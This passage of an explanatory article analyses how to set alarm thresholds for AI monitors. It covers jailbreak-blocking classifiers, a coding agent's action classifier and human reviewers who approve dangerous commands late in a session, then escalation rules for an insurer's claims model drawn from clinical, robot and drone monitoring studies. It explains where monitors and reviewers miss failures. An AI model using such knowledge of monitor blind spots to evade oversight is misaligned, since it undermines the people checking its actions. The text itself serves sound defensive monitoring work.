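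A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor that uses less compute. A linear probe reads the model's activations during every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model, and the final score combines the two. The system ran for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic (55,000 alarms per million queries), and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries (500 per million). The probe's alarm rate is practical only because a machine handles the second stage.

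They also compared four designs. Computation is measured relative to the previous generation of classifiers, not to the model. The third column shows how often people hired to attack the system found a serious way around it.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
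| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The version of the old system used in this comparison already refused only 0.073%, so the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is not mainly due to the probe. Adding the probe made the system cheaper and harder to break than the previous two-stage design, but slightly increased refusals. These figures include refusals of real attacks, so the false-positive rate should be somewhat lower, though they don't show what share of the alarms was real.

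Companies sometimes accept more false alarms to improve safety quickly. Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that might produce false positives, as Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

For coding agents, each alarm covers a much smaller unit, a single action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's riskier actions, such as running a command, before they happen. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions as text. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real agent actions from staff use. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, reduced this to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

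If an agent takes 100 such actions and the false alarms are independent, a rate of 0.4% means that 33% of harmless sessions contain at least one false alarm. That would be too many if every alarm stopped the work. In Anthropic's system, an alarm blocks only that action, and the agent usually finds another way. A person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An insurer's claims model could similarly ask the customer for a clearer scan before involving a handler.

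Probes take very little compute to run, as noted earlier, and collecting the activations for them need not add much. Gao found that recording one layer's activations slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.067% when it processed eight requests at once, and by too little to measure when it processed one. Most operators will spend more on people to read the alarms than on running the probe.

### What reviewers do with frequent alarms

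The arithmetic so far depends on reviewers recognising the bad decisions they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on this. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission for its actions. In each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

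Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than in their own code. But Anthropic's data on ordinary use fit the same explanation. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. People may read more carefully when they are asked less often and about something more substantial, although plans may also need changing more often than commands.

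Hospitals have much longer experience with false alarms. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cites studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Overrides don't seem to decline as clinicians get used to the alerts. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for drug-allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

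Many of these alerts are unnecessary, so overriding one isn't always a mistake. But clinicians who see many false alarms can come to dismiss real ones automatically, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* summarises a study of British hospitals, which found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and surveyed them only once, so it can't show that the alerts were the cause.

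One hospital's experience gives a rough idea of how many false alarms are too many. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept it. In the example of a million decisions, only 6.5% of alarms under the strict threshold were real, a lower share than the roughly 8% of useful alerts in the hospital's original system. A monitor can therefore look worthwhile on paper and still produce a queue that people stop reading properly.

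A stricter threshold can therefore catch more mistakes even though it flags fewer of them. Suppose reviewers facing the loose threshold's 10,089 alarms a day recognise 5% of the bad decisions they see, as the testers did late in their sessions, while those facing the strict threshold's 1,070 alarms recognise 17%, as the testers did early on. The loose threshold flags 90 bad decisions, and the reviewers stop four or five of them. The strict one flags only 70, but the reviewers stop 12. Claims handlers may well do better than the testers, and the insurer can find out by adding some payments it knows to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the handlers stop.

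## How can the two signals be combined in one escalation rule?

The cost formula used so far assumes that a handler who sees a wrong payment always stops it. The testers who approved dangerous commands show how unrealistic that can be, so the formula needs one more quantity. Let *p* be the probability that a decision is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes through, *C* the cost of a review, and *r* the chance that the review prevents the loss. Acting at once costs *pL* on average. Escalating costs *C*, plus (1 − *r*)*pL* for the mistakes the reviewer misses. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

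*C* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

If a review costs €10, a wrong payment costs €200 and handlers stop every mistake they see, the threshold is 5%, as before. If they stop half, the threshold is 10%. If they stop only 5%, as the testers did late in their sessions, it rises to 100% and no review is worth its cost. The threshold also depends on the size of the claim. A wrong payment of €2,000 justifies a review at a 1% risk even if handlers miss half of the mistakes, so the insurer shouldn't use the same novelty threshold for large and small claims.

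### From two scores to one probability

Neither novelty score is a probability of failure, so the insurer has to calibrate both scores against actual mistakes. It could divide last month's claims into groups by the two scores, have handlers check some claims in each group thoroughly, and use the share of wrong payments as *p* for that group. With more data, it could fit a logistic regression that predicts mistakes from the two scores.

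If handlers check every flagged claim but only a random 1% of the rest, each unflagged claim in the sample should count 100 times. Otherwise the estimated failure rate will be far too high.

Suppose a model approves 10,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the mistakes (type A) involve a strange document, and half (type B) involve an ordinary document that leads to unusual processing. The input detector catches 80% of type A and 10% of type B. The activation detector catches 20% of type A and 70% of type B. Each flags 5% of the correct payments, and their alarms are independent within each group (type A, type B and correct payments).

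| Alarms | Wrong payments | Correct payments | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11.5 | 25 | 32% |
| Input only | 33.5 | 470 | 6.7% |
| Activations only | 33.5 | 470 | 6.7% |
| Neither | 21.5 | 8,935 | 0.2% |

The insurer should escalate any claim that sets off at least one alarm if the threshold is 5%, but only claims that set off both if the threshold is 10% because handlers miss half of the mistakes. The choice of rule therefore depends on how many mistakes the handlers catch as well as on the detectors.

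### Either alarm, both alarms, or one after the other

Each detector alone catches 45% of the mistakes. Escalating when either detector raises an alarm catches 78.5%, but the false-positive rate is 9.75%, nearly double that of one detector. Escalating only when both raise an alarm cuts the false-positive rate to 0.25% but catches only 11.5% of the mistakes.

A two-stage rule uses the detectors to select claims for a second check and escalates only those that fail it. Suppose a larger model rereads every claim with at least one alarm, at €0.10 each, and escalates 89% of the wrong payments it rereads and 10% of the correct ones. The rules compare as follows, with savings net of review costs.

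| Rule | Mistakes caught | False alarms | Net saving if handlers stop every mistake | Net saving if they stop half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 45 | 495 | €3,600 | −€900 |
| Either alarm | 78.5 | 965 | €5,260 | −€2,590 |
| Both alarms | 11.5 | 25 | €1,940 | €790 |
| Either alarm, then a larger model | 70 | 97 | €12,200 | €5,220 |

The two-stage rule does best because the second check is accurate and needs few resources. The second check cannot catch a mistake that the first stage misses, so the first stage should flag cases generously. The result also assumes that the larger model's errors are unrelated to the detectors' errors. If the larger model misjudges pet-sitting bills as the claims model does, it will not catch those mistakes.

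The either-alarm rule raises twice as many false alarms as a single detector, so a fair comparison adjusts the thresholds until each rule flags 5% of the correct payments. If the scores follow bell curves, the either-alarm rule then catches about 67% of the mistakes, compared with 45% for one detector and 41% for the both-alarm rule. Most of the improvement therefore remains at the same number of false alarms.

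That improvement depends on the detectors catching different mistakes. The recall of the either-alarm rule is the sum of the two recalls minus the share of mistakes both detectors catch, here 45 + 45 − 11.5 = 78.5%. Suppose we replace the activation detector with one that has the same recall as the input detector on each type, 80% of A and 10% of B. If the two detectors catch mistakes independently within each type, the pair catches 57.5%. If they catch exactly the same mistakes, the pair catches 45%, the same as the input detector alone.

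Overlapping false alarms help the either-alarm rule but hurt the both-alarm rule. If the same harmless invoices set off both detectors, the either-alarm rule flags only 5% of correct payments instead of 9.75%. The both-alarm rule also flags 5%, so it loses its one advantage, a lower false-alarm rate. The runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested were nearly independent, both in the errors they caught and in their false alarms.

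### Tests on robots and drones

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that stops a robot if either of two detectors raises an alarm. This rule worked well with detectors that targeted different failures. One measures how much the robot's successive plans contradict each other, and the other is a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress.

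When the robots mostly failed by confidently doing the wrong thing, the plan detector caught 44% of failures. Adding the video model raised this to 93% and increased the false-positive rate by 7%. When the robots behaved erratically, the plan detector caught 99% of failures on its own, and adding the video model raised recall by one point and the false-positive rate from 6% to 13%. On a real robot that pushed a chair, one detector caught eight of ten failures and the other caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

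Agia and colleagues also tested three detectors that, unlike these two, measure novelty. They compared the robot's observations with those from earlier successful runs, using activations from the robot's own network or from one of two separate networks. When the researchers changed the size of the box the robot had to close, all three detectors flagged every run, although the robot succeeded in 41% of them. An either-alarm rule that included a detector like this would stop the robot in every such run, however good the other detector was.

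*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) tested a two-stage rule. In the first stage, a small language model encodes a description of what a drone sees, and the rule flags the observation if its encoding is unlike those of earlier observations. This stage is an input detector because the encoder is separate from the system that flies the drone. A larger language model then decides whether to continue or to use one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

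The second stage matters because many anomalies are harmless. In a test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 without step-by-step reasoning chose one for 97% of the dangerous anomalies, but also for 54% of the harmless ones. The invented example above uses GPT-4's rates.

GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average to reason in their hardware tests, and a drone can pass its last safe landing place in that time. Their system therefore plans several escape routes in advance and keeps them all available until the answer arrives. In 500 simulated scenarios, it always reached the landing place that the language model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay did so in 23% of scenarios, and one that began planning only after the alarm did so in 15%.

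An insurer can hold a payment to allow time for the second stage. Making time is much harder with an AI agent that deletes files or sends money, because the second stage has to finish before the agent takes a step that nobody can undo.

### Adding the scores

With two separate thresholds, a claim can fall just short of both and go through, although the combined evidence justifies a review. Research on selective classification with OOD data deals with this problem. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) describes the aim as jointly rejecting inputs of a kind the model never learned and familiar inputs that it gets wrong. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) lets the user set how much each group matters.

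Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for this problem. Let π be the share of claims that are of a new kind. For a claim *x*, let *e*(*x*) be the probability of a mistake if the claim is of a familiar kind, and let *g*(*x*) be how much more common such a claim is among new kinds than among familiar ones. If reviewers stop every mistake, the rule in the insurer's terms is to escalate when

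*e*(*x*)·*L* + (*L* − *C*)·π/(1 − π)·*g*(*x*) > *C*

The first term is the expected loss from an ordinary mistake, and the second accounts for the chance that the claim is of a new kind. With the usual costs and π at 1%, the second term is about €1.92 times *g*. Suppose a claim has a 4% chance of an ordinary mistake and is three times as common among new kinds (*g* = 3). The terms are then €8 and €5.76. Each is less than the €10 cost of a review, but they add up to €13.76, so a handler should review the claim.

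The practical difficulty is *g*, because the insurer doesn't know what new claims will look like. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that nobody can reliably learn the best rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the distributions. They propose estimating it from familiar data together with an unlabelled mixture of familiar and new cases. The insurer can use its incoming claims as this mixture, although it may need many of them if new kinds of claim are rare.

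In practice, the gains from using two scores have been modest. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an image classifier's answer only if it passes both a confidence threshold and a novelty threshold, which is an either-alarm rule. They measure performance by F1, which is out of 100 and rewards accepting correct answers and rejecting everything else. They chose the thresholds using one set of unusual images and tested them on another. Using both thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0, against 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for novelty alone. Choosing the thresholds on the test images themselves would have given 31.9, so poorly placed thresholds lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it.

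Most of their other results use the thresholds that work best on each test set. With thresholds chosen this way, two scores can never do worse than one, because a threshold that accepts everything makes the extra score irrelevant. Even so, the improvement was small. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, the best pairing raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 on obviously different images and from 67.4 to 67.7 on similar ones.

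### Distance from past mistakes

The rule that Franc and colleagues derived charges the full loss for acting on any claim of a new kind. That suits a pet-sitting bill, for which the model has no correct answer, but not a Portuguese invoice that the model reads correctly. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, avoid the problem by comparing each new case with two sets of earlier cases, those the model got right and those it got wrong. If *u* is the distance in activation space to the nearest correct cases and *v* is the distance to the nearest mistakes, the nearest-neighbour version of their score is essentially

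log(*v*/*u*)

A low score means that the case is closer to past mistakes. The methods were compared on seven image collections, most with a change of style or conditions, by the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible acceptance threshold. This average was 9.8% for plain nearest-neighbour distance and 5.9% for the new score. A simple measure of confidence, the gap between the model's two highest class scores, did slightly better at 5.7%, and combining it with the new score reduced the average error rate to 5.0%.

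On shifted product reviews, combining the signals helped even less. Plain nearest-neighbour distance gave 21.3%, the new score 14.2%, confidence alone 13.9% and the best combination 13.6%. An insurer that already has a useful confidence score should therefore check how much a distance score adds before paying to maintain one.

The method also needs labelled mistakes, though perhaps not many. On ImageNet, the combination did as well as confidence alone with about one labelled image per class, and better with about ten.

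However, a score that ignores harmless novelty can also miss harmful novelty. Suppose an invoice with a forged letterhead is 20 units from the nearest correct payment and 20 from the nearest mistake. The ratio is 1 and the score is 0, the same as for a familiar invoice halfway between the two groups. An insurer worried about failures it has never seen should keep a separate limit on plain distance.

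### What the encoder leaves unexplained

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* combines familiarity and novelty in one score. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, start from the familiarity hypothesis, that detectors mostly respond to missing familiar features. Their score for an image is

*A* = *F* + *w*·*G*

where *w* is a weight that balances the two parts. *F* is an ordinary activation distance, the sum of the distances to the two nearest normal images. *G* measures how much of the image the network leaves unexplained.

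The method computes *G* with a B-cos network. For any one image, the network's whole computation is equivalent to multiplying the image by a single list of weights. Training pushes these weights to line up with the parts of the image that matter for the output, so the weights can serve as an explanation of the output. *G* is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the explanation and the image. If an image consists of two equally strong parts, (1, 1), and the explanation covers only the first, (1, 0), the similarity is 0.71 and *G* is 0.29. If the explanation covers both equally, *G* is 0.

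This only partly combines an input signal with an activation signal. For small visible defects, *G* compares the explanation with the image, and for unfamiliar kinds of object, with activations from an earlier layer.

The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.953 over eight benchmarks, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method. Adding *G* raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.91 when dogs were normal and wolves were the anomaly, but it made no difference for trucks and pickup trucks. On photographs of manufactured goods with small defects, the combined score reached 0.893, well below the 0.991 achieved by a method specialised for such defects.

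Sivaprasad and Fritz report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies in their abstract, but about 40% fewer false positives in their results. They also chose the thresholds knowing the correct answers, so an insurer shouldn't expect a reduction of that size in either kind of error.

A similar score could in principle detect the extra line for €600 of "wellness services" that the claims model ignored. It might also flag every invoice with a decorative border, since the model rightly ignores that too. The insurer would also need a model built from B-cos layers, which an ordinary language model doesn't have.

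### Start from the error the system can tolerate

So far we have treated each decision as either right or wrong, but many errors are too small to matter. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed a monitor that takes this into account. In their simulation, an aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates its position from camera images. The network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and rain or snow can make its estimates badly wrong.

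They first decided that the steering system should handle errors of up to 1.3 metres in the distance from the centre line and 7 degrees in direction. The steering system plans its movements so that errors within these limits are safe. The fallback is to brake to a stop, which doesn't require the camera.

The monitor is an input detector, an autoencoder's reconstruction error. But instead of setting the threshold to flag a fixed share of ordinary images, they collected 100 trial runs and recorded the detector's score at the moment the position error first exceeded the limits. They then set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all such moments. If *n* of the trial runs contain an excessive error, the probability of missing one in a new run is at most

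δ + 1/(*n* + 1)

where δ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. To guarantee a miss rate of 5% or less, *n* has to be at least 19, and a useful threshold needs somewhat more. The guarantee holds only if new runs have the same mix of weather as the trials.

In 900 further runs, the monitor raised almost no false alarms, even with the miss rate limited to 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed. The remaining stops were unnecessary, because an excessive position error doesn't always lead to an accident.

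An insurer could decide that overpaying by €5 is acceptable and calibrate its detectors only on mistakes above, say, €50. Strange invoices on which the model is off by a few cents would then not lower the threshold. The insurer should also choose a fallback that doesn't depend on whatever failed. If the software that extracts text from the scan has garbled the total, a stronger model that reads the same text would help little, but requesting a clearer scan might help.

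### Which response suits which alarm?

Responses differ in cost and success rate, so the insurer can also use the threshold formula to choose between them. Each response costs *C* + (1 − *r*)*pL* on average, and the insurer should pick the cheapest. Suppose a stronger model costs €0.10 per claim and stops 60% of mistakes, a handler costs €10 and stops 90%, and a wrong payment costs €200. The stronger model is worth using once the risk exceeds about 0.1%, and the handler is the better choice above 16.5%. With the probabilities from the invented example, claims with one alarm would go to the stronger model and claims with both would go to a handler.

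A safe fallback suits cases where waiting does little harm, or where the document's quality is too poor for anyone to judge it. Asking the customer for a clearer scan may delay a correct payment by a day or two, but it rarely does worse harm.

When many claims drift in the same way, reviewing every one wastes money. If 400 invoices in a clinic chain's new template all set off the input detector, reviewing them all costs €4,000. Holding them all and checking 59 at random costs €590. If none of the 59 is wrong, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate among these payments is below 5%, the threshold for reviewing them all. Before the insurer adds the template to its reference data, it should rule out organised fraud, because forged invoices in that data would make later forgeries look normal.

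For safety-critical systems, Hodge and colleagues similarly recommend that an update strategy, written before deployment, specify what happens immediately after an alert, how staff assess its impact and how they fix the cause. This separates the job of the handler who holds a payment from that of the engineer who investigates a cluster of alarms.

The table applies this to the four combinations of ordinary and unusual inputs and activations. The suggested responses are based mostly on reasoning, and the last column gives the most closely related test.

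| Input | Activations | Suggested response | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Pay, but send a small random sample to handlers | Reasoning only |
| Unusual | Ordinary | Have a stronger model reread the claim; if many claims share the same oddity, check a sample | A second model sorted harmless from dangerous anomalies for an air taxi, but that test didn't use activations |
| Ordinary | Unusual | Rule out a recent model update, then have a handler compare the decision with the policy | Rerunning stored cases revealed threshold drift in probes; activation detectors caught planted behaviours, but their value for natural mistakes is unproven |
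| Unusual | Unusual | Hold the payment and send it to a handler, or ask for a better document | Holding a safe position during a slower check worked for drones after an input alarm; the response to a double alarm is reasoning |

When an ordinary input produces unusual activations, the handler needs to know that the document probably looks fine. Otherwise they are likely to glance at a routine invoice and approve it. The alarm should therefore include the relevant policy terms and the model's decision, so that the handler checks how the model got from the terms to the decision.
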